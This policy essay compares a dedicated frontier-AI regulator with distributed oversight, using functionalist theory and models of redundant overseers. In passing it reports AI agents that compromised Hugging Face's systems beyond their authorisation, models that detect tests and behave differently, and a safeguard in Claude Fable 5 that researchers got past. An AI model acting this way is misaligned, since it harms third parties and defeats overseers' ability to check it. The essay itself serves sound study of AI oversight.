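# Who should oversee frontier AI: a dedicated regulator or distributed control

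## What overseeing frontier AI involves and who could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Overseeing it involves setting standards, finding out what developers are doing, judging it, stopping it where necessary, and checking afterwards that the decision was sound. A government can give most of these jobs to a dedicated regulator, a public body whose main legal task is overseeing frontier AI. Or it can leave them to several parties (the firms themselves, auditors, standards bodies, existing agencies and courts), which is called distributed oversight. Which of these jobs need a specialised institution, and which can others do about as well?

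### Why the question is open in December 2026

The leading American developers now say they want outsiders to test their models before release. By mid-July 2026, the heads of three of them had each published a plan, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them. The plans differ on who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body like FINRA, which polices American brokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amodei and Hassabis agreed that Washington should regulate them, "differing mainly on who holds the authority", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

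Two essays published hours apart on 30 November renewed the disagreement over who should oversee frontier AI. Amodei asked for a law that would let public bodies block a model, while Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that the laboratories would agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also treats who decides as the main difference between the two proposals.

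President Trump favours "self-policing". In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The firms have since promised to hire the external auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports.

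Congress may want more than that. Democrats take over both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the president can veto a bill, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an opening for light-touch rules. So part of the disagreement is still over how much binding oversight there should be at all.

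### A handful of firms and a moving target

The models that count as "most capable at a given time" keep changing, and legislators need a fixed definition, so bills tend to use the amount of computing that goes into training. The House's FRONTIER Act and a failed Utah bill both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the Utah bill kept its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Such a threshold is easy to check, but it measures computing rather than capability, so it will become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

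Any sensible threshold would cover only a few firms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, refers to "roughly five frontier labs". A government could send its own staff to all five, whereas it would have little choice but to rely on private inspectors if there were thousands. The institute likewise suggests that, at this scale, government-run assessment could be faster than building a private assessor industry from scratch.

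### Five jobs, followed through one case

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in thirty days. The developer's testers find that the model can break into the control software of water utilities in an afternoon, with a network connection and hardly any human help. What has to happen, and who does it?

Oversight requires standard-setting, which means writing down in advance what counts as too dangerous. A usable standard specifies the capability, the test that detects it and the consequence of a positive result. A legislature can write it into a statute, an agency into a regulation, a standards body into a technical protocol, or the firm into its own policy. Whoever picks the measure can strongly affect the outcome. OpenAI proposed in its November essay to set capability thresholds partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's figures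 come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Monitoring requires access to information that a developer may hold alone. Thirty days before release, only the firm knows about the water utilities finding. An outsider learns of it if the law requires a report, if evaluators work inside the company, if an employee talks, or if a tester with early access happens to find the same thing. Monitoring also has to cover multiple firms, which no developer can do alone. OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

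Assessment is judging what the information means. The developer in the example replies that it has trained the model to refuse such requests and put a filter in front of it. An assessor tries to get past both, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Assessment is separate from monitoring and can fail even when monitoring succeeds. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only in a July audit. By then the agents had compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two parties can also assess the same facts differently. TechCentral reports that when Amazon researchers got past a safeguard in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could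 do the same things.

Control is the power to order or stop something, such as making the firm postpone the release, restrict it to selected customers, or shut the model down inside the company too. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control exists only where identifiable people can prevent or interrupt an action while that can still change the outcome, so warning, auditing and publishing do not count. Many designs fall short of this. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that required a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. It found that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

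Oversight also involves review, which checks a decision after it is made. A developer that thinks an order to wait is mistaken may want a court or tribunal to lift it, and if the overseer allowed the release, the water utilities may want to know why. The US government's action against Fable 5 shows what happens without this function. The Commerce Department put that model and its sister model Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with, as Axios puts it, "no established rules, protocol or playbook". This was not really an appeal, because Anthropic was negotiating with the officials who gave the order. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises Amodei's November essay, in which he proposes giving government the power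 to block models but tying it to "a well-defined administrative process".

The division into five tasks is a working one, and other writers divide oversight differently. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. SCSP's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, uses only two tasks: identifying high-consequence uses of AI and applying rules to them. Dividing oversight into five is useful because each task can fail while the others succeed.

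### Who could do them

A dedicated regulator would hold most of the five functions, under a statute that lets it write rules, demand information, and test and block models. Similar American agencies are the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (TechCentral).

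A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public supervisor. FINRA, for example, writes rules for Wall Street, monitors trading every day, licenses professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such bodies.

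Under a third arrangement, government licenses private auditors, or independent verification organisations, to examine developers. Government then has to police a market of auditors, which may be easier than policing AI directly or may be just as hard.

Existing agencies can use their current powers to oversee AI in their own fields, such as medicines, banking or exports. SCSP considered these agencies best placed to combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of a sector, though a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector.

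Finally, a legislature can leave the decision to the firm and let people sue for damages if a model harms them. The prospect of paying damages gives the firm a reason to be careful.

Here is the water-utility case again, with each arrangement in its pure form.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who learns of the finding | Who judges it | Who stops the release | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
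| Dedicated regulator | The regulator, under a statute | The regulator, through compulsory reports and inspection | The regulator's staff | The regulator | A court |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, with its supervisor's approval | The organisation, from its members | The organisation's testers | The organisation, if the law makes its approval compulsory | Its own panel, then the supervisor or a court |
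| Licensed private auditors | The licensing authority, at least in outline | The auditor, as far as its access goes | The auditor | Nobody, unless the law ties release to a pass | The licensing authority or a court |
| Existing agencies | Each agency for its field | Whichever agency has a reporting rule that fits | That agency, if it has the experts | An agency whose powers happen to reach the model | A court |
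| Firms answerable to courts | The firm, with an eye on the law of negligence | The firm alone, until somebody sues | The firm first, a judge later | The firm, or a judge by injunction | A higher court |

Because of the weak cells, hardly anyone proposes a pure form. FINRA is itself a mixture, a private body overseen by a public agency. Amodei's November scheme combines evaluators inside the firm, testing by "government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", and a public power to block. Hassabis's body would start with voluntary tests and might later make them a condition of entry to the US market. The September accord provides for some monitoring and assessment, but because it is voluntary, it gives no outsider the power to order a stop. Asking whether such schemes are "a regulator" or "self-regulation" is not very useful unless one asks it separately for each function.

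Combining the two approaches also has drawbacks. SCSP warned that if a central office reviews a system before a specialised agency does, one may end up rubber-stamping the other's work. Creating a new body also leaves existing powers in place. TechCentral points out that the government could still use export controls, as it did in June, under a standards body like Hassabis's.

### What makes frontier AI hard to oversee

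Much of the expertise an overseer needs is in the firms themselves. SCSP reviewed ways to bring it in as early as 2023 and found drawbacks to each. Permanent officials are expensive and lose touch with what the companies are doing. Fellows on loan from industry know the current methods, but they may later take what they have seen to a competitor. Outside contractors may not put in enough hours for a complex review. Industry fees would help cover the cost but could make the overseer dependent on the companies it watches. That can lead to capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. The models are also becoming more opaque. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". The institute campaigns for compulsory audits, so it has a stake in the matter.

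The models also change faster than public bodies usually act. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, released Fable 5.2 in November. By the time a year-long appeal ended, the developer would have replaced the model in question, perhaps more than once. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Still, developers partly choose this pace. Stanton reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. An overseer could therefore lengthen the time available for checking if it had real control, but would otherwise have to keep up with the developers.

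Checking models only at release misses part of the danger, because companies use their newest models internally first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that the trend, taken far enough, points to a system that designs its own successor. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face were running in internal training and evaluations, with no customer involved. An overseer who first saw a model thirty days before launch would have been too late for that incident. This is why Amodei wants the blocking power to cover internal training and deployment as well.

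Some releases cause harm that cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no authority can recall them. Control over such decisions has to come beforehand, as Rosenbacke and colleagues insist, because a court that awards damages afterwards can only deter. A single careless firm is enough to cause this kind of harm, which was Amodei's reason in November for refusing to trust self-regulation "as a complete solution". But stopping a model can also do harm. The June shutdown cut off Anthropic's customers worldwide all at once, on a judgement that the company disputed. These risks support both strong control before release and quick review of any order to stop a model.

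### The evidence available

Nobody can compare twenty years of frontier AI with and without a dedicated regulator, so the evidence has to come from several imperfect sources.

Political and institutional theory can explain why a job might need its own institution, or why several overseers might all miss the same fault, but it seldom shows how large these effects are. Estimates of their size have to come from experiments and natural experiments on auditors and inspectors, which measure what happens when one thing changes, such as who pays the auditor. These studies come from other industries, and the overseers in them mostly check against a known standard, which frontier AI often lacks.

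Case studies of nuclear power, aviation, offshore drilling and medical devices show how whole oversight systems worked over decades, including how they responded to disasters. But there are few of them, and researchers tend to examine an industry closely after something has gone wrong, so the studies are better evidence of how an arrangement can fail than of how often it does. The only direct evidence about AI oversight is its record up to December 2026. That record is short, and much of it comes from the companies being overseen.

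## Functional theories and whether a function needs its own institution

Supporters of a dedicated regulator often start from the claim, which few people dispute, that somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous model. They then argue that a regulator could do it, so the country needs one. The general form of this argument is that a society must perform function F, institution I performs F, and therefore the society needs I. But someone who prefers an industry body or the courts could substitute that institution for I and reach a different conclusion from the same need.

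Social scientists argued over this inference for much of the twentieth century. Functionalists, who explain institutions by what they do for society, often relied on it, but some of the most useful criticism came from other functionalists.

### Merton and functional alternatives

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton found three assumptions in earlier functionalist work and called them debatable and unnecessary. His critique appears in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, a collection of passages from the 1968 edition of his main book.

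Functional unity is the assumption that an established practice serves society as a whole. Merton allowed that this assumption might be tolerable for the small, close-knit societies that anthropologists studied. In a large modern society, a practice can help some groups and harm others, so he wanted analysts to specify whom it serves. For example, the June order against Claude Fable 5 may have helped the public while hurting Anthropic's customers.

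Merton preferred the working rule that a lasting practice probably has a net benefit, either for society or for "subgroups sufficiently powerful to retain these forms intact". This is weaker than universal functionalism, which assumes that every lasting practice must be useful. If an agency has lasted fifty years, its age does not show whether it survived because it protects the public or because the firms it licenses find it convenient.

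The idea of indispensability conflates the claim that society needs certain functions with the claim that it needs the institutions now performing them. A person can accept that somebody must stop dangerous models but deny that only one kind of agency can do it. Merton argued that "the same function" may be "diversely fulfilled by alternative items", which he called functional alternatives, equivalents or substitutes.

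He thought that only some alternatives could replace an existing institution, because the parts of a society depend on one another. He called this limit structural constraint. For example, a private auditor can replace a government inspector only if a law gives the auditor access and an authority acts on the findings.

Merton also considered what happens when no official body performs a function. The framers of the American constitution had divided power so widely that people who wanted something done often found nobody with the authority to do it. Party bosses consolidated the scattered power and met the need unofficially. The Fable 5 episode looks similar, because the Commerce Department had no established procedure and fell back on export controls. When an institution is missing, officials may therefore perform its function with whatever tool they already have, without the safeguards that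 a purpose-built law might include.

Replacing an institution can also remove benefits that were never part of its official purpose. Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, distinguished the consequences that people intend and recognise from those they neither intend nor recognise. His example was the Hopi rain ceremony, which does not bring rain but may hold a scattered group together. Similarly, a developer's in-house testers look for dangerous capabilities, but they may also teach the company's engineers how the model fails. A law that moved all testing outside the company could unintentionally end that teaching.

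### What a need can prove

The philosopher Carl Hempel put the inference into logical form in 1959. He already had a strict standard for explanations. As Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, recounts, Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had required an explanation to be a valid deductive argument with true premises and at least one general law. Functional explanations, in Hempel's reconstruction, run roughly like this:

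1. The system is working adequately.
2. It works adequately only if condition N holds.
3. If item I were present, N would hold.
4. Therefore I is present.

The conclusion does not follow, because line 3 makes I sufficient for N, but the conclusion requires I to be necessary. Hempel's own example, as Cummins restates it in *Functional analysis*, was the heartbeat, which circulates the blood and so secures conditions that the body needs to work properly. A patient on a heart-lung machine satisfies the first three lines without a beating heart. It follows only that at least one of I₁, I₂ and so on up to Iₖ is present, where these are all the items that could each bring about N.

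Hempel was explaining things that already exist, while a legislator is deciding whether to create something. The legislator is in a worse position because nobody can assume line 1, that society is already coping with frontier AI. The need supports only a recommendation to have at least one of I₁ to Iₖ, provided that the list is not empty. Choosing among them requires a separate comparison.

The need also has to be specific. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski tied cultural practices to "vital needs", but *Functionalism in Sociology*, an encyclopedia article, objects that such needs are too general to show why only one practice could meet them. "Society needs AI oversight" is also too general, since almost any arrangement would meet that need. "Someone outside the company must learn of the water-utility finding before release" is a better statement of the need, because an arrangement can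 fail to meet it and one can compare institutions by how often they fail.

### Functions in political science

In 1960 the American political scientist Gabriel Almond proposed seven functions for comparing countries with very different institutions. The four input functions were political socialisation and recruitment, interest articulation (groups voicing demands), interest aggregation (combining demands into programmes) and political communication. The three output functions were rule-making, rule application and rule adjudication. He claimed that all political systems perform these functions and that every political structure performs more than one. Courts make rules when they set precedents, and ministries that apply rules usually help to draft them.

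If Almond was right, no plan that gives each function its own body will keep the functions separate. An agency with the power to stop models will end up setting standards too, because each decision to stop or allow a model shows developers what counts as too dangerous. His list only partly matches the five oversight functions. Standard-setting, control and review correspond to his three outputs, and monitoring resembles communication. Assessment has no obvious place, perhaps because establishing the facts in ordinary politics seldom takes a laboratory.

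Almond and G. Bingham Powell revised the scheme in 1966. They moved socialisation and recruitment to a separate level concerned with maintaining the system, and they added "capabilities", such as how far a government can regulate behaviour or raise resources. Two testing offices with the same formal function can differ greatly in capability if one has ten staff and the other has three hundred.

The political scientist David Easton described politics as a loop in which authorities turn demands and support into decisions, and the effects of those decisions feed back into the next demands. The model applies to any number of organisations, as long as information circulates. At OpenAI, information stalled for about two months, until the July audit showed what the agents' traffic meant. That happened inside a single company, so putting every function in one organisation does not guarantee that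 feedback reaches the people making decisions. Having several organisations creates more hand-offs that can fail, but also more chances for somebody to notice a failure, a trade-off that reliability theory addresses.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann gives the best theoretical support for specialisation. He thought modern society consists of systems that each sort the world by their own code. Law distinguishes legal from illegal, science true from false, the economy payment from non-payment, and politics holding power from not holding it. No system can do another's work, so a judge's ruling cannot make a model safe, nor does a laboratory result make its release unlawful.

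Luhmann's systems are forms of communication spread across society, and one organisation can take part in several of them. The FDA, for example, needs both chemists and lawyers, and employs both. If his theory is correct, AI oversight must include real science and real law, and neither can replace the other. But the theory does not determine whether the same organisation should handle both, so it is not an argument for an AI agency. Luhmann also made comparing functional equivalents central to his method, which suggests that he did not consider particular institutions indispensable.

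### Objections to functional explanation

Critics had deeper complaints than a faulty inference. According to *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, functional explanations look suspect because they account for a practice by a purpose that usually belongs to society or a group, not to any individual. Émile Durkheim, for instance, claimed that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity, which raises the question of who or what arranged it for that purpose.

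Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made the best-known version of this objection. A practice may have benefits that nobody intended, but those benefits explain the practice only if they help keep it going. Elster therefore wanted functionalists to show how the benefits feed back into the practice, and he thought they rarely did.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1968, before Elster's critique, that such loops exist and researchers can test for them. Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, quotes him as calling functional explanations "merely a special case of causal theory". The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended them by appealing to general laws, without requiring a mechanism. Schwartz (1993) argued that Elster's insistence on mechanisms provides a better defence of functional explanation than Cohen's laws do. Kincaid thinks some standard objections are wrong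 and considers what evidence could support such explanations. Most of these defenders accept that a functional explanation needs evidence and think researchers can find it.

A regulator's creation is easy to explain, because legislators set up the agency deliberately and write its purpose into the statute. It is harder to explain why the agency would still perform that function twenty years later. A danger to the public doesn't by itself guarantee the agency staff or funding. If its money, recruits and political allies all come from the industry, being lenient may help it survive.

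Critics also called functionalists conservative, since someone who looks for the use of every institution will tend to defend them all. Merton answered that this happens only when the analyst counts benefits and ignores harms. Counting only harms produces the opposite error, the utopian belief that any institution can be removed without disturbing the rest. People can easily make either mistake about frontier AI, by listing what existing agencies already do and concluding that they are enough, or by listing those agencies' failures and assuming that a new agency would have none.

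### The premises that would repair the argument

The original argument becomes valid if one adds a premise ruling out the alternatives. There are three plausible candidates, and each needs different evidence.

If only one institution can perform a function, the strongest conclusion follows: the function needs that institution. But this condition is rarely true of a whole institution. It is more often true of a legal power, such as compelling a company to hand over records.

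**The equivalents are much worse.** Others could perform F, but with more failures or at a higher cost. If pₑ and pᵢ are the yearly chances of a disaster under the equivalent and under the institution, H is the harm, and cₑ and cᵢ are the costs, then the institution is worth having when

(pₑ − pᵢ) × H > cᵢ − cₑ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that private auditors would leave a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident and a regulator would leave a 1% chance. The regulator would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, so it would be worthwhile if its extra cost, including the cost of delaying useful models, were below that amount. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but studies of auditors in other industries can at least indicate what raises or lowers the risk under private auditors.

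**Two functions conflict when one body holds both.** A developer that judges its own model has a reason to find it safe. Somebody else must therefore do the judging, but the premise does not establish who. It can also count against a dedicated regulator, which may have conflicts of its own if it holds most of the functions.

### Applying them to the five functions

Legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and firms can all set standards, such as a rule about cyber capabilities, and a statute can make a privately written protocol binding. Firms do have a conflict of interest, as OpenAI's proposal to set thresholds partly by a measure calculated from its own internal code illustrates. That is a reason to give an outsider the final say over the standard, and a standards body under public supervision could fill that role. Deciding how much danger the public should accept is different from designing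 a test, and an elected legislature, or an agency acting on its instructions, has a claim to make that decision that engineers do not.

Monitoring has no substitute for the power to compel disclosure, since the developer may be the only one with the relevant information. But a law can compel disclosure without creating a full regulator. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry of frontier models. Developers who want to deploy a model would confidentially tell the government its size, its training data, the tests they ran and what they know about its risks. They would face penalties for fraud or omissions but would not have to pass any test. Hadfield calls the registry a possible "seed crystal" for later agencies, so it is compatible with a regulator but does not depend on one.

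Its main gap, for the risks considered here, is that a duty that begins when a developer seeks to deploy a model would miss internal training and evaluations, where the Hugging Face incident began. Covering internal use would require a broader reporting duty, which a legislature could add either to a registry or to a regulator's powers.

Control comes closest to requiring a public institution, since only the state can lawfully force an unwilling company to stop. But an existing department or a court can hold that authority, as the June export controls showed. Buyers can also help enforce it. In Hadfield's scheme, commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so an official could quickly halt a model's use across the market by suspending its registration. This would do little about a model that the developer uses only in-house, and nothing to recall weights that people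 have already copied. For those cases, the overseer needs power to act against the developer beforehand. A dedicated regulator might exercise that power much better than a department relying on laws written for other purposes, but that claim needs evidence.

The conflict premise is strongest for review, where it weighs against concentrating every function in a regulator. An agency that has just ordered a shutdown is a poor judge of whether the shutdown was justified, so the appeal must go to a court or to a tribunal independent of the agency. An ordinary court may be too slow for a model that the developer will replace within months, which favours a faster, more specialised tribunal.

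Assessment, the remaining function, seems at first to fit the "much worse" premise best. A specialised body could hire scarce experts, develop test methods and see several developers' models. Private auditors could do some of this too, as could existing agencies if they had the staff. But comparing these options assumes that at least one of them can assess the models.

### When nobody can judge the system

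*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) questions that assumption. It examines six arrangements, from software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and orders them by how far the AI's capability exceeds the overseer's. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct or halt the system.

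At the low end, secrecy is the obstacle. COMPAS, a sentencing tool used in American courts, predicts reoffending barely better than untrained volunteers. A statistician with access could check it, but its owner protects the method as a trade secret, so a law forcing disclosure would solve much of the problem. At the high end, Rost finds obstacles that disclosure does not remove. Recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and full access to their weights and training logs is not enough to determine how they will behave outside tests. In other cases, an AI system is part of the process meant to oversee it, which could happen to any regulator that relies on AI tools to test AI.

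Hadfield describes both a lack of access and a lack of scientific understanding, though her registry mainly addresses access, which a law can fix. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but developers keep the most advanced models and the methods behind them private. Giving an overseer access would help with that but would not supply the missing science. For example, nobody fully understands why training a model on insecure code can also make it recommend hiring a hitman to deal with a spouse.

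In Hempel's terms, the list of functional equivalents may be empty, meaning that no institution can establish that a model is safe. If no available method can do so, moving assessment from a firm to an auditor or a federal agency will not change that. The new assessor might be more honest about its uncertainty, which would be worth something, but it might also issue certificates that nobody should trust.

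The evidence for this is thin so far. Rost did all the ratings himself, using a framework he had developed, and presents the results as hypotheses. He also cannot separate the effect of capable AI from the effect of weak institutions with this sample. He rates the FDA's accountability as strong, for example, but the FDA has a mature legal regime and reviews mostly narrow devices that its staff can still understand. It has authorised no generative ones. The voluntary commitments combine the most capable models with the weakest institutional design. None of his six cases is a well-funded body with legal powers over frontier models, which would be a better test.

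An overseer does not always have to match what it oversees. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a tester can show that a safeguard is inadequate by breaking through it, without understanding the whole model. But failures are easier to demonstrate than safety, so such checks help more with rejecting models than with approving them.

The difficulty also affects the five functions unequally. Rost found that correction and resilience seemed to respond more to good institutional design than legitimacy did, and he suggests that a capability gap does the most damage where overseers must follow the reasoning under review. Intervening from outside requires less understanding. If that is right, a legislature can still improve control when assessment is poor by tying orders to things officials can observe, such as which networks a model can reach and who may use it. In the water-utility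 case, an agency that could not tell whether the developer's filter would work could still order the company to keep the model off outside networks until someone could tell.

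## Models of overlapping overseers and how they fail

A government that does not trust any one assessor to recognise a dangerous model can use several, so that one might notice what the others miss. Aircraft designers build in backups for the same reason, and in 1969 the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that public administration should too. Later researchers worked out what happens when overseers make the same mistakes, leave the work to one another or compete for a firm's business.

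### Landau's case for redundancy

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) describes a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

He also defended duplication in government, which reformers often regard as waste. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. He thought removing duplication was especially unwise when officials act as if they know what they are doing but do not. People who assess frontier AI often act with the same unfounded confidence.

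Suppose three overseers examine every frontier model before release: a government testing office, a private auditor and an industry body. Each misses 30% of the dangerous models, and any of them can stop a release. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same dangerous model is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A specialist regulator with better staff might miss 5% on its own, so the three weaker overseers would do better together. These figures are invented, and the 2.7% holds only if every overseer examines every model, errs independently of the others and can stop a release.

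### Shared causes of error

Overseers may use the same benchmark, hire the same testing contractor or trust the same summary from the developer. A flaw in any of these can make several safeguards fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose a fifth of each overseer's misses come from such a shared cause. All three overseers then miss the same 6% of dangerous models (0.2 × 30%). Their other misses, 24% each, are still independent and coincide in about 1.4% of cases (0.24³). About 7.4% of dangerous models now slip through, more than the specialist's 5%.

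Adding a fourth overseer would only reduce the figure to 6.3%, and no number of them could bring it below 6%. Even if only a tenth of the misses had a shared cause, the three overseers would do no better than the specialist. The number of overseers therefore matters less than how different their methods are. But even different methods may fail together on frontier AI, because a model that can recognise tests might behave well in three quite different ones.

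Overseers can also apply a standard perfectly and still pass a dangerous model, because the standard omits the danger. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticise two leading theories of industrial accidents, partly for confusing reliability with safety. Redundancy makes it more likely that somebody carries out a check correctly, but not that the check covers the relevant danger.

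### More guards, less security

After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could reduce security through common-mode error (his term for common-cause failure), social shirking and overcompensation.

An extra guard can add a new risk, such as secretly working for the attackers. An extra AI overseer also adds a risk if it needs access to a model's weights, because thieves then have another place to steal them from. If each overseer has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of three has a leak is almost 3%. A government therefore has to weigh the dangers that extra overseers would catch against the leaks they make more likely.

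Overcompensation means taking more risks because one feels protected. A developer might submit a doubtful model, assuming that somebody will catch any problem. The effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of redundancy. Three independent overseers let through about one-eleventh as many dangerous models as one alone, so the developer would have to submit about eleven times as many before the public was worse off, or four times as many with the shared cause.

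Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure overall. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent, but not how often they occur at real sites.

In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added other harmful effects, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards suggested that these effects had appeared at some American plants after 2001. But Bunn thought the arguments showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and left open whether more guards would bring a substantial benefit. The same seems true of AI overseers.

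### Leaving the work to others

Unlike the backup parts in Landau's airliner, officials may work less hard when another agency can do the same job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier models for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed. In his model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies then choose their policies or levels of effort, and their goals may differ from the principal's. Agencies can therefore free-ride, each leaving the work to the others.

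In the example, suppose that with more work the private auditor could miss 20% of dangerous models instead of 30%. If it were the only overseer, the extra work would stop ten more of every hundred dangerous models. Alongside two others that each miss 30%, it would stop only 0.9 more, because at least one of the others would have caught the rest anyway. The auditor therefore has less incentive to do the same extra work, and so do the other two. If all three do less work until they each miss 37%, together they are no better than the specialist.

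Redundancy can still be worthwhile if the agencies do not share the legislature's aims. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) cites Ting's model for this result. An unwilling agency is a poor safeguard, so adding a second agency helps more than it would if the first were diligent.

Independent overseers can have a large advantage over a single specialist when the industry might capture any of them. If every overseer has a one-in-ten chance of serving the industry so completely that it stops nothing, the specialist's expected miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, while the rate for the three independent overseers rises from 2.7% to 5.1%. This assumes that the industry captures each overseer separately. If the same few developers pay or lobby all three, capture becomes another shared cause of failure and much of the advantage disappears.

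### Letting the firm choose

Suppose the law requires approval from only one of the three overseers and lets the developer choose which. This time the overseers miss 10%, 30% and 50% of dangerous models. If all three examined every model, 1.5% of dangerous models (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5) would get past them. But a developer with something to hide will go to the most lenient overseer, so its dangerous model has a 50% chance of approval.

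This is regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm chooses the most lenient overseer or jurisdiction. The strictest overseer might be excellent and still protect nobody, because the firms it would stop go elsewhere. Some careful developers might choose it for their reputation, which would make its record look better without making careless developers any safer. If officials assigned overseers at random, the miss rate would fall to the average of 30%, and if they always assigned the strictest one, it would fall to 10%. Who assigns overseers can therefore matter more than how many there are.

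The calculation also assumes that miss rates stay the same. If overseers depend on fees from the firms that choose them, the strict ones may lower their standards to win business. Public agencies can have similar problems even when they don't charge fees. Freeman and Rossi mention accounts of the 2008 financial crisis in which banks turned to sympathetic regulators to counteract stricter ones. They think this is most likely where one agency can block, dominate or neutralise the others.

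### Cases that belong to nobody

In the earlier example, three independent overseers each miss 30% of dangerous cases. If 10% of dangerous cases fall outside everyone's remit, all of those slip through, as do 2.7% of the remaining 90%, for a total of about 12.4%. Even perfect overseers would miss the 10%. These cases might involve models that a developer uses only internally, or general-purpose systems that no sector's agency considers its own.

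Agencies may leave such a gap unfilled even when everybody knows about it. Buzbee, a law professor, explains why with the idea of a "regulatory commons". Where many regulators could act on a problem and none has clear responsibility for it, each has reasons to leave it alone. The public is unlikely to blame any particular one for the status quo. A regulator that does act cannot control the others, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective, and it may get little credit for the effort.

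Fertiliser and other runoff from farms, for example, washes down the Mississippi each spring and helps create a zone in the Gulf of Mexico with too little oxygen for most marine life. Several federal agencies deal with water, wildlife or farming, but none can do much about the runoff alone.

There is little reason to assume that overlaps and gaps in government were carefully designed. Freeman and Rossi describe congressional committees that seek to expand the agencies they oversee, and lawmakers who compromise by splitting a job between agencies with different priorities. Other overlaps accumulate as successive Congresses add new duties to old ones. Overlaps that arise in these ways might provide useful redundancy, but partly by luck.

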